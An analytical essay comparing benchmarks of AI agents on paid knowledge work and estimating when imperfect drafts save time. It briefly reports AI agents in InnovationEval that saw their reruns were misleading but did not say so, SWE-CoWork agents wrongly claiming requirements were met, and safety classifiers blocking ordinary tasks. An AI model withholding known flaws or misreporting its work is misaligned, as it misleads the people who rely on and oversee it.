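The same training shapes both a model's work and its judgement of that work. If a model tends to rate charts with more labels as more informative, it will add labels to its own chart and later prefer that crowded chart to a designer's simple one. Hiding who made each chart wouldn't help much. An employee has similar biases, but can show the chart to a colleague and notice when the colleague is confused.

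The earlier calculation about lucky runs also shows what self-review can achieve. Suppose an agent writes several drafts and hands in the one it rates highest. If $r$ is the correlation between its ratings and the drafts' true quality, and both follow bell curves, the chosen draft will on average be better than a typical one by

$$\text{real gain} = r\,m_n\,\sigma$$

If an agent chooses among five drafts that differ by about ten rubric points, it gains 11.6 points when it judges their quality perfectly. If the correlation $r$ between its judgments and the drafts' true quality is only 0.3, it gains 3.5 points, and if $r$ is zero, its choice is no better than random. In every case the agent picks the draft it likes best and may be more confident than before. When an agent repeats a training run until it gets a good result, $r$ is zero, because chance differences between runs aren't evidence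 about the method.

Repeated review has a similar limit. If three reviewers each independently caught 30% of the faults in a report, together they would catch about 66%, because all three would miss $0.7^3$, or 34%. One model that reads its own report three times may find the same 30% each time. A model from another company would probably catch some of the rest, but fewer if it tends to miss the same faults.

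Self-review works for faults that leave a trace, such as a program that crashes, a total that doesn't match the sum of its parts, or a broken link. An agent that checks for these will find them whatever it thought of its work beforehand. InnovationEval's agents didn't need better judgement to see that their reruns were misleading, because they had already recognised it, but they didn't report it.

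### Why the same models can prove theorems

Fable 5.2 couldn't produce a single piece of work that Epoch would have accepted from an employee, even though Anthropic had released it with a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The model produced that proof in 30 hours, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians searched for a proof for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles completed one in the 1990s, and very few people can follow every step of his proof.

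The model knew that the theorem was true and roughly how to prove it, so the achievement isn't evidence against the complaint about reused ideas. In August, Epoch AI thought that AI had probably innovated most in mathematics, but that its insights so far were of a kind that people regularly have. AI mathematics has advanced a great deal since then, so that judgement may already be out of date.

The Fermat proof does show how valuable a reliable check is. A proof checker goes through every step and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before, however highly the model rates its own argument. If a step fails, the checker identifies exactly where, and the model can try again thousands of times without a person reading any of the attempts.

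Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

A model with a 2% success rate can be extremely useful in mathematics, because a proof checker rejects the incorrect proofs, but nearly useless to Epoch, because a reviewer can mistake bad research for good. Suppose a model writes 100 research reports, of which two are good, and a reviewer recognises both but also mistakes 10% of the bad ones for good. The reviewer will pass about 12 reports, only two of them good.

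InnovationEval falls between the two. It had a clear numerical goal, but the agents still did badly, so a measurable goal isn't enough. Each measurement required a training run that used part of a limited budget, and the scores were noisy enough that a useless method could look good. A proof checker takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so resubmitting a false proof won't get it accepted.

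*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* makes the related observation that its own agents work best on problems that are theoretical or need little computing, whose results a person can check at a desk. The paper answers the objection that such results are trivial by noting that the agents searched the literature for each one and set aside those already known. It adds that if the rest were so easy, it is odd that nobody had published them. It also says that experimental researchers can use agents, at least for the thinking part of their work.

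People qualified to judge open-ended research are harder to find. When Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write research papers for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they asked researchers who had written the original human papers to review the agents' versions. Few employers could arrange such a review for every report.

Some judgement can be turned into written checks. For example, a rule that no more than 1% of runs may return a blank answer would have stopped Astra's pilot experiment immediately, and Epoch could easily add it to the instructions. But people can only write rules for faults they foresee, and researchers are useful largely because they notice faults that nobody foresaw.

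## How other tests of paid work compare

Other researchers have given AI models work that people get paid for, and the best scores on their tests range from about 4% to 74%. Hong reported no passes on Epoch's test. The tests used different models, but much of the spread comes from differences in the tasks and in what counts as a success.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from 2025 produced nearly opposite results. Models soon matched human experts on OpenAI's GDPval. But the best agent at first completed only 2.5% of projects acceptably on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI.

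For GDPval, OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations that do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task described in Epoch AI's February 2026 review of such benchmarks, an account manager at a medical equipment firm has to prepare a quote for a possible client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. An expert compares the model's work with a professional's and picks the better one or calls a tie.

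By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, so its work was at least as good as the professional's 74% of the time. If two equally good professionals tied as often, each would match or beat the other 57% of the time (the 14% of ties plus half of the other 86%), so the model was well ahead of the professionals. However, the winning piece in a comparison may still not be good enough to use.

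In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on jobs that people had already done for money, mostly through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They paid freelancers $41 on average for a copy of an old project, along with the client's brief and files. The 240 projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The freelancers had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, but a few very long projects raise that figure, and the median was 11.5 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Trained evaluators compare the two pieces of work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's.

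The first top score, 2.5%, is about six of the 240 projects. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4%, which is three or four projects more. Both this score and GDPval's 74% predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by many months. The Center for AI Safety has since published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a report that covers the newer GPT-5.5, so the 4% is probably out of date.

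### Why one score was 74% and the other 4%

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar passing marks. Both count work as a success if people judge it at least as good as a professional's, and Epoch AI treats GDPval's combined wins and ties as the figure most comparable with the Remote Labor Index. So most of the 70-point difference must come from the tasks or from the tools the agents had.

The Remote Labor Index includes only work that someone can judge by looking or listening, because its evaluators look at the results in a web viewer. It leaves out back-end programming, for example, and any project that required talking to people. The remaining projects are mostly multimedia, which current models are weak at. One project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and the freelancer who did it reported spending 60 hours. GDPval mostly asks for text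 and office documents, which models handle much better.

Task length probably matters too, but it can't explain the whole difference. A third benchmark in Epoch's review, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They take an expert only about two hours, yet the best model scored 30% in February, compared with 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. Its developers tuned the tasks to be hard for models and buried the relevant files among irrelevant ones. The marking also differed, with an AI grader checking the answers against a rubric.

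The agents' tools accounted for some of their low score on the Remote Labor Index. In the first round they had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Their simulated desktop ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use weaker substitutes. In another set-up, agents made videos with a separate Google model, and its mistakes, such as garbled lettering, counted against them. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the tools probably don't explain most of the failures.

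Both benchmarks are tidier than a job at Epoch because they give the model everything it needs and almost nothing else. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score is weaker evidence of a model's ability to find the right sources when the benchmark has already selected them, and of its ability to decide what to produce when the benchmark has already fixed the form of the output. Freelancers often get a complete brief, so this is a smaller problem for the Remote Labor Index than for GDPval, which covers mostly salaried occupations.

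Mazeika and colleagues also tried rubrics but dropped them. In early trials, they found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, where quality is hard to specify. They instead asked evaluators for an overall verdict with a written reason. Epoch's rubrics could have the same weakness, so Fable 5.2's score of 82% may overstate the quality of its work, and an editor might not want to publish even a piece that scored 100%.

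An overall verdict depends more on the person giving it, but the evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. If that figure describes verdicts on work that nearly always fails, it is weak evidence of how they would handle a borderline case. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything.

### GDPx and the choice of fields

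GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, another broad benchmark of agents' work, are meant to represent the economy. Kan and colleagues say that benchmarks like these cover fields chosen by share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They consider this a mistake, at least for tracking the best models, because much of the economy's work isn't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2.

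Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields in *GDPx* by where they expected the best models to earn back their cost. Their launch post of 2 November predicted that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue would come from a limited set of such industries. Choosing fields this way is sensible for finding out where an expensive model is worth buying, but it makes GDPx a poor guide to how much of all paid work AI can do, which is closer to what GDPval was for.

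GDPx is also very hard. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12%. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3%, Fable 5.2 had 16.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9%. In law and finance a model normally gets credit only for a complete success, which helps explain the low scores.

The top two models finish in the opposite order on GDPx from Epoch's test, but GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is small. If each of the 206 tasks were pass or fail, GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed about 40 and Fable 5.2 about 34. If only one of the two passed on 40 of the tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra would lead 23 to 17 on those tasks. Forty tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven more than two times in five. So GDPx is only weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is the better model, even in the fields the test covers.

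Refusals also affect the scores. Both companies run safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous-looking requests, and these sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment. GDPx counts a blocked task against the model. Kan and colleagues therefore calculated a second ranking that left out those three fields and gave partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI led that ranking too, so differences in refusals don't explain why Fable 5.2 came second.

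They also noticed that many people online had turned against GPT-6.2 Astra, and agreed that OpenAI's newest models are extremely unpleasant to work with. They think these opinions reflect a model's manner more than its intelligence. If so, an unpleasant manner may count against a model in Epoch's test, since a chart or an article has to be pleasant for its readers as well as correct, but it has little effect on GDPx results.

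### Two simulated workplaces

Employees usually have to find out from other people what a task involves, and two benchmarks from the end of 2026 require AI agents to do the same. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) has 101 programming assignments, each in a different real code repository. The agent gets a short handover note and works in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. Hidden tests then check its program.

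The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. This is close to Epoch's October result, in which the two best models averaged 65% and did not meet the employee standard on any task. But a computer marked the assignments here, so Epoch's preferences about charts can't be the only reason for such a pattern.

SWE-CoWork also bears on the objection that the models in Epoch's test had nobody to ask. When Xuan gave two models the full requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. Agents that could ask questions still missed requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 took 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but ended up with only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when someone put off answering. When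 agents reported that they had met a requirement, the tests showed they were wrong 31% of the time.

Fable 5.2 did far better in the other simulated workplace. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies. In each, an agent must get through a nine-hour working day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine requests while running a project across several departments, parts of which only the colleagues can do. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to change its priorities without forgetting what it has already started. The handbook runs to 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

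Software checks the outcome, and an agent passes a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%). Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, Fable 5.2's true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 80%.

The all-or-nothing rule widens the gaps between models' scores, as it would at Epoch. If a day consisted of 20 independent duties, a model that did each one correctly 98% of the time would pass 67% of days, while a model at 92% would pass only 19%. So the weaker models may be doing most of the work correctly and still failing most days.

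A strict passing mark therefore doesn't always lead to scores near zero. ORGWorld's is as strict as Epoch's, but its duties have definite outcomes that a program can check, such as whether the agent followed a procedure in time. The agent doesn't have to decide which of twenty results is interesting. Simulated colleagues may also be easier to deal with than real ones, who are sometimes on holiday or misremember what they agreed to.

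### METR and tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in their November update of METR's time horizon. The trend on the longer tasks is as steep as before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task frontier models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

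Measurements at that length are less reliable. Most of the human working times in the new set are estimates, presumably partly because it is expensive to pay several experts to spend a week or more on the same problem. If the estimates for the longest tasks are wrong by a factor of two, the horizon is off by one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at the current rate.

METR has only a few open-ended tasks, and they have no such scale. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design task had the same result as Epoch's test and closely resembles it, since in both an employer judges work that it might use itself.

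Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. It isn't clear how a model can be slightly above the bar without producing anything useful. Perhaps the rating describes the general quality of the designs, while researchers would use one only if it also answered a question they cared about.

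OpenAI reports a similar divide, with its models doing worse on tasks its employees give them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original set. Faisal describes how the author Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference using internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that the real tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The estimates from METR's chart were roughly five hours for Google and eleven for OpenAI, or 33 and 41 times as long.

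Those ratios don't measure judgement alone. A task from a busy colleague is often badly specified, and "success" inside a company may mean that someone was happy with the result, while on METR's original tasks it mostly means passing an automatic check. Even so, different definitions are unlikely to explain a difference of more than thirty times.

### Mollick's "almost"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, viewed Fable 5.2 much more favourably than Epoch did. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the model is "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He calls the model "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

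Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its release and gave it several large jobs, each described in a sentence or two. In one, he asked it to start a business that needed 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about parks and water projects before the projects go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped before the business started trading, so the experiment tested the plan and the demo but not whether Fable 5.2 could run a company.

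Another job shows more clearly what Mollick means by jagged. He asked Fable 5.2 for an enjoyable version of a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the second included a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

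Mollick's experience fits Epoch's findings better than his verdict suggests. Epoch would have graded the joyless version, because it gave models a single attempt. He also compared Fable 5.2 with people, whose first drafts often fall short of Epoch's standard too, so a model could be as good as most experts and still pass none of Epoch's tasks. But his evidence is less rigorous, because he chose the jobs, judged them alone and had no human attempts at the same prompts for comparison.

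### Tasks, passing marks and models

The table compares the tests and gives the date of each score. The GDPval, Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents scores come from models several generations old.

| Test | Source of tasks | Who or what judges | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Experts, side by side | At least as good as a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
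| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Trained evaluators | A reasonable client would accept it | 4% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them | An AI grader | Facts in a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPx | 14 specialist data companies | Varies by field | A complete success in law and finance | 19.3% (November 2026) |
| SWE-CoWork | Real code repositories, simulated colleagues | Hidden tests | Every requirement met | Under 8% (November 2026) |
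| METR's evaluation designs | METR's own research | METR staff | Staff would find it useful | None (November 2026) |
| Epoch's test | Epoch's own work | Epoch, by hand | 100% of the rubric | None (November 2026) |
| ORGWorld | Simulated companies | Software | Every duty done, nothing forbidden | 69.6% (December 2026) |

Fable 5.2 is the clearest case of results differing because of the tasks. It got through about 70% of ORGWorld's days but met the standard on none of Epoch's tasks, although both tests require complete success. Both kinds of work seem to be common in offices. Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 descriptions of knowledge work from O*NET into 18 activities. Analysis, design and creative production, which roughly cover Epoch's tasks, make up 26% of the descriptions. Administration, coordination and carrying out procedures, which are closer to ORGWorld's tasks, make up 23%. These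 are counts of descriptions, not of workers or hours.

The effect of the passing mark is clearest where the same results were scored in two ways. The leading models' scores on SWE-CoWork fell from 63% to under 8% when Xuan counted finished assignments instead of individual tests. Fable 5.2's two scores in Epoch's test were 82% and zero. Fable 5.2 might have passed a few tasks if Epoch had used GDPval's rule, under which work passes if it is at least as good as an employee's. It would probably still have failed many, judging by how poorly its predecessor's graph compared with the designer's.

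If the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, Epoch's score of zero is again compatible with a true pass rate as high as 24%. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index, SWE-CoWork and GDPx fall within that range, so Epoch's result is also less of an outlier than it looks. A model that could do 70% of Epoch's tasks would almost never fail all of them.

Differences between models are easiest to see within a single test. On ORGWorld, Fable 5.2 leads most of the field by at least 50 points. The order also changes with the kind of work. Gemini 4 Carbon came second on ORGWorld but fifth on GDPx, and Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's test but trailed it by three on GDPx. Fable 5.2 is probably the better choice for work like Epoch's, while the two are too close to separate in the fields GDPx covers.

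## What work below the standard is worth

No model passed any of Epoch's tasks, but Hong and colleagues accept that output below the standard can still help. They argue that somebody has to evaluate it and fix each mistake, so the employer still needs that person, and that people can hand over a task only when a model reaches 100% on it. They expect much more economic impact as models reach that threshold on more tasks, and suggest this may be one reason AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores.

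The value of a draft that falls below the threshold depends on how long someone needs to check and repair it, and a rubric score doesn't measure that time.

### When a faulty draft saves time

Suppose an employee needs eight hours to write a report and one hour to check an AI's draft of it. An acceptable draft saves seven hours. If the employee rejects the draft and starts from scratch, the report takes nine hours instead of eight. If $p$ is the chance that a draft is acceptable, the expected time is

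$$1 + 8(1-p) \text{ hours}$$

This is less than eight hours whenever $p$ is above 12.5%. The threshold is low because a good draft saves seven times as much time as a bad one wastes.

The employee could also ask for another draft. If every draft has the same independent chance $p$ of being acceptable, the employee will check $1/p$ drafts on average, spending an hour on each. The break-even point is again one in eight, but the savings above it are much larger.

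| Chance that a draft is acceptable | Redo a rejected draft by hand | Ask for new drafts until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6 hours | 20 hours |
| 12.5% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 25% | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100% | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The last column is probably too optimistic for work like Epoch's, because a model that clutters one chart will tend to clutter the next.

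OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) contains a similar calculation. OpenAI had announced that frontier models could do the benchmark's tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but the paper puts GPT-5's speedup at only 1.12 to 1.39 times when an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every draft passed. Checking therefore takes about 28% as long as doing the task, so a draft needs a 28% chance of passing, not 12.5%, to be worth requesting. The formula gives the lower speedup, 1.12, if experts accept about 39% of drafts and redo the rest themselves. Asking for new drafts instead, at the same acceptance rate, would give about 1.4.

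A rejected draft that the employee can repair saves time if checking and repair together take less than eight hours. None of the drafts in Epoch's test were acceptable, so an employee who redid every one would have been better off without AI. But if repairs took three hours on average, the same drafts would have cut an eight-hour job to four hours, including checking.

One fault can spoil most of the work, so Fable 5.2's score of 82% doesn't measure how long the repairs would take. They would take about an hour and a half on an eight-hour task if repair time were proportional to the share of criteria missed. To repair GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, someone would have to raise the token budget, rerun the failed tests and rewrite the conclusions. Claude's drafts of Anson Ho's newsletter article were worse still, and he gave up on repairing them and preferred to start again.

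An employee who can tell after an hour whether a draft is worth repairing loses at most that hour. The employee loses more if the draft looks repairable and they give up only after trying to fix it.

### Errors that are hard to notice

So far the employee has caught every fault. Suppose instead that half of the drafts are faulty, a repair takes two hours, and the one-hour check catches 80% of the faulty drafts. Each fault that gets through costs somebody $C$ hours later. The expected time is then

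$$1 + (0.5 \times 0.8 \times 2) + (0.5 \times 0.2 \times C) = 1.8 + 0.1\,C \text{ hours}$$

If a missed fault adds ten hours of work, the total is 2.8 hours and the draft still saves a lot of time. The saving disappears if a missed fault adds 62 hours, which is plausible when, for example, a client has already based a decision on a wrong figure.

If the check catches only half of the faulty drafts, the expected time becomes $1.5 + 0.25\,C$, and the saving disappears when $C$ reaches 26 hours. But the employee's own time falls from 1.8 hours to 1.5 because they repair fewer drafts, so worse checking looks like higher productivity on a timesheet.

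People also make mistakes that nobody notices. If 5% of the employee's own reports contained such a mistake, only the AI's mistakes beyond that rate would count against it. With the 80% check, the break-even figure would then double to 124 hours.

Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost:

$$\text{break-even defect cost} = \frac{\text{time saved per task}}{\text{extra undetected faults per task}}$$

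A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks is worth using only if each extra fault wastes less than 600 minutes. In another of Lijo's examples, two analysts use AI for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other finishes in six minutes without checking, but leaves the other 28 minutes of work to whoever finds the errors.

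Lijo also works out when it is sensible to stop checking altogether. Let $\kappa$ be the average time needed to find a fault that is there, $R$ the time to repair it and $c$ the later cost of missing it. Under Lijo's assumptions, checking stops being worthwhile when the share of faulty drafts falls below

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If it takes five minutes to find a fault, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that gets through, the limit is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a model is below that limit, an employer would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of task and find no faults. Epoch gave each model one attempt per task in October, so even a perfect score would have been far too little evidence that the next draft didn't need checking.

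People may stop checking much earlier than this. In the same example, if a model is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time and a worker believes its error rate is a tenth of the true rate, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time lost later is counted.

Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when told the true rate, and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was a single AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so people may behave differently.

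Better models could make this problem worse. Mollick found that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to put on a checklist.

### What AI companies report about their own work

AI developers say they get a lot of use out of models that need supervision. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

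An AI model that succeeds 35% of the time can still be useful. If a task takes an employee eight hours and checking the model's attempt takes one, checking every attempt and redoing the failures would take an average of 6.2 hours per task. This assumes that failures are easy to recognise.

Anthropic's figure and Epoch's test measure different things. Anthropic's figure counts the code that Claude wrote, no matter how many corrections an engineer requested before accepting it. Claude could therefore write 90% of the code and still never meet the engineers' standard on a first attempt. Code is also easier to check than a research plan, because a programmer can run it.

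OpenAI's measure is closer to Epoch's because it counts whole tasks that agents finished alone. But OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate and presumably favoured those they expected an agent to manage. Epoch gave all six models the same tasks, whether or not they suited AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise since March. The average also depends on the mix of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

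OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed much of the work most like Epoch's. It also gives some support to the idea of gradual gains, because over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, and a count of unaided successes would exclude all of these.

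On a broader measure, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. This is very close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 for AI research tasks. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. So Claude can write nearly all of the code while leading only about a quarter of the work.

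Both companies are describing products they sell, and each chose what to measure. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's 26%. The companies' staff are unusually experienced with agents and can use a lot of computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October. The median American software engineer earns roughly $530 per working day, based on the salary figure Ho used in February, so an ordinary company could save a lot of time by using agents this heavily and still lose money.

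OpenAI's researchers seem to think the help is worth it. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement, much as Epoch did.

The Rundown AI reports that METR, in an outside check on Anthropic, found the company's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. If METR is right, AI that falls short of replacing researchers has already had a large effect on at least one company's output.

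### Time saved and lost in independent studies

Randomised trials have produced very different results, several of which Lijo collects. In a 2023 study, developers using the coding assistant Copilot finished a small programming task in 56% less time. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In another experiment, consultants using AI were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. They were also faster on a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right, which timing alone would not have shown.

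The average from METR's trial is also a poor guide to individual tasks. The developers worked on 246 issues (bugs or requested features), and METR assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Since nobody did the same issue both ways, Lijo could establish only that AI saved time on somewhere between 3% and 82% of the issues. AI could have saved time on most of them and still slowed the developers down on average, if it added enough time to the others.

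METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it considers the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefited most from AI were also the most likely to refuse, the experiment would understate the speedup. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026).

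The refusals show that developers value the tools, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Participants in METR's first trial substantially overestimated the benefit. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found the same tendency on simple tasks. In that study, 600 people predicted how long a task would take them alone and with help, and the researchers timed a separate group doing the tasks. The same tendency is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's survey. Design is one of the areas Epoch tested, and *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) notes that designers often cite time savings as a reason to use AI, but that few studies have measured them.

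Most of these trials predate the models in Epoch's test by a year or more, so they are poor evidence of what Fable 5.2 would save. They better support the claim that the saving needs to be measured, because benchmark scores and users' impressions aren't good substitutes.

### Sudden or gradual gains

The threshold view and the gradual view can both be right about the eight-hour report, because they concern different quantities. When the chance of an acceptable draft rises from 12.5% to 90%, the expected time falls from eight hours to 1.8. Reaching 100% saves another 0.8 hours and dropping the check saves one more hour, so most of the time saved comes before the threshold.

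Output per employee follows the opposite pattern. At 90%, one person working an eight-hour day can produce about four and a half reports. At 100%, that person can produce eight, and once nobody has to check the drafts, the employee's time no longer limits output. So an employer who wants shorter hours or a somewhat smaller team will see gains early, while one who wants to produce hundreds of reports has to wait until the drafts no longer need checking.

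The threshold's sharpness depends on whether people can gradually check less as models improve. In Lijo's model, the ideal checking time shrinks steadily to zero, with no jump. But Lijo's AI reviewer took an all-or-nothing approach, switching near the error rate at which checking stopped being worthwhile. An employer with a fixed rule, such as having an editor read everything before publication, would also see a jump when it dropped the rule.

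Epoch's own practice is in between, since it partly automated basic charts when the model got them right most of the time. It also expects AI to give researchers a substantial boost well before it fully automates their work. As AI helps them more, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of their time, and OpenAI expects this to limit further progress.

Across a whole economy, even sudden changes would look gradual if they came at different times. If 1,000 kinds of task crossed the threshold at different times over ten years, about two would cross each week. A visible jump would require many tasks to cross at about the same time. Epoch's results make that somewhat more plausible, because the models failed at quite different tasks for similar reasons, such as poor judgement about what matters. A model without this weakness might pass several of them at once.
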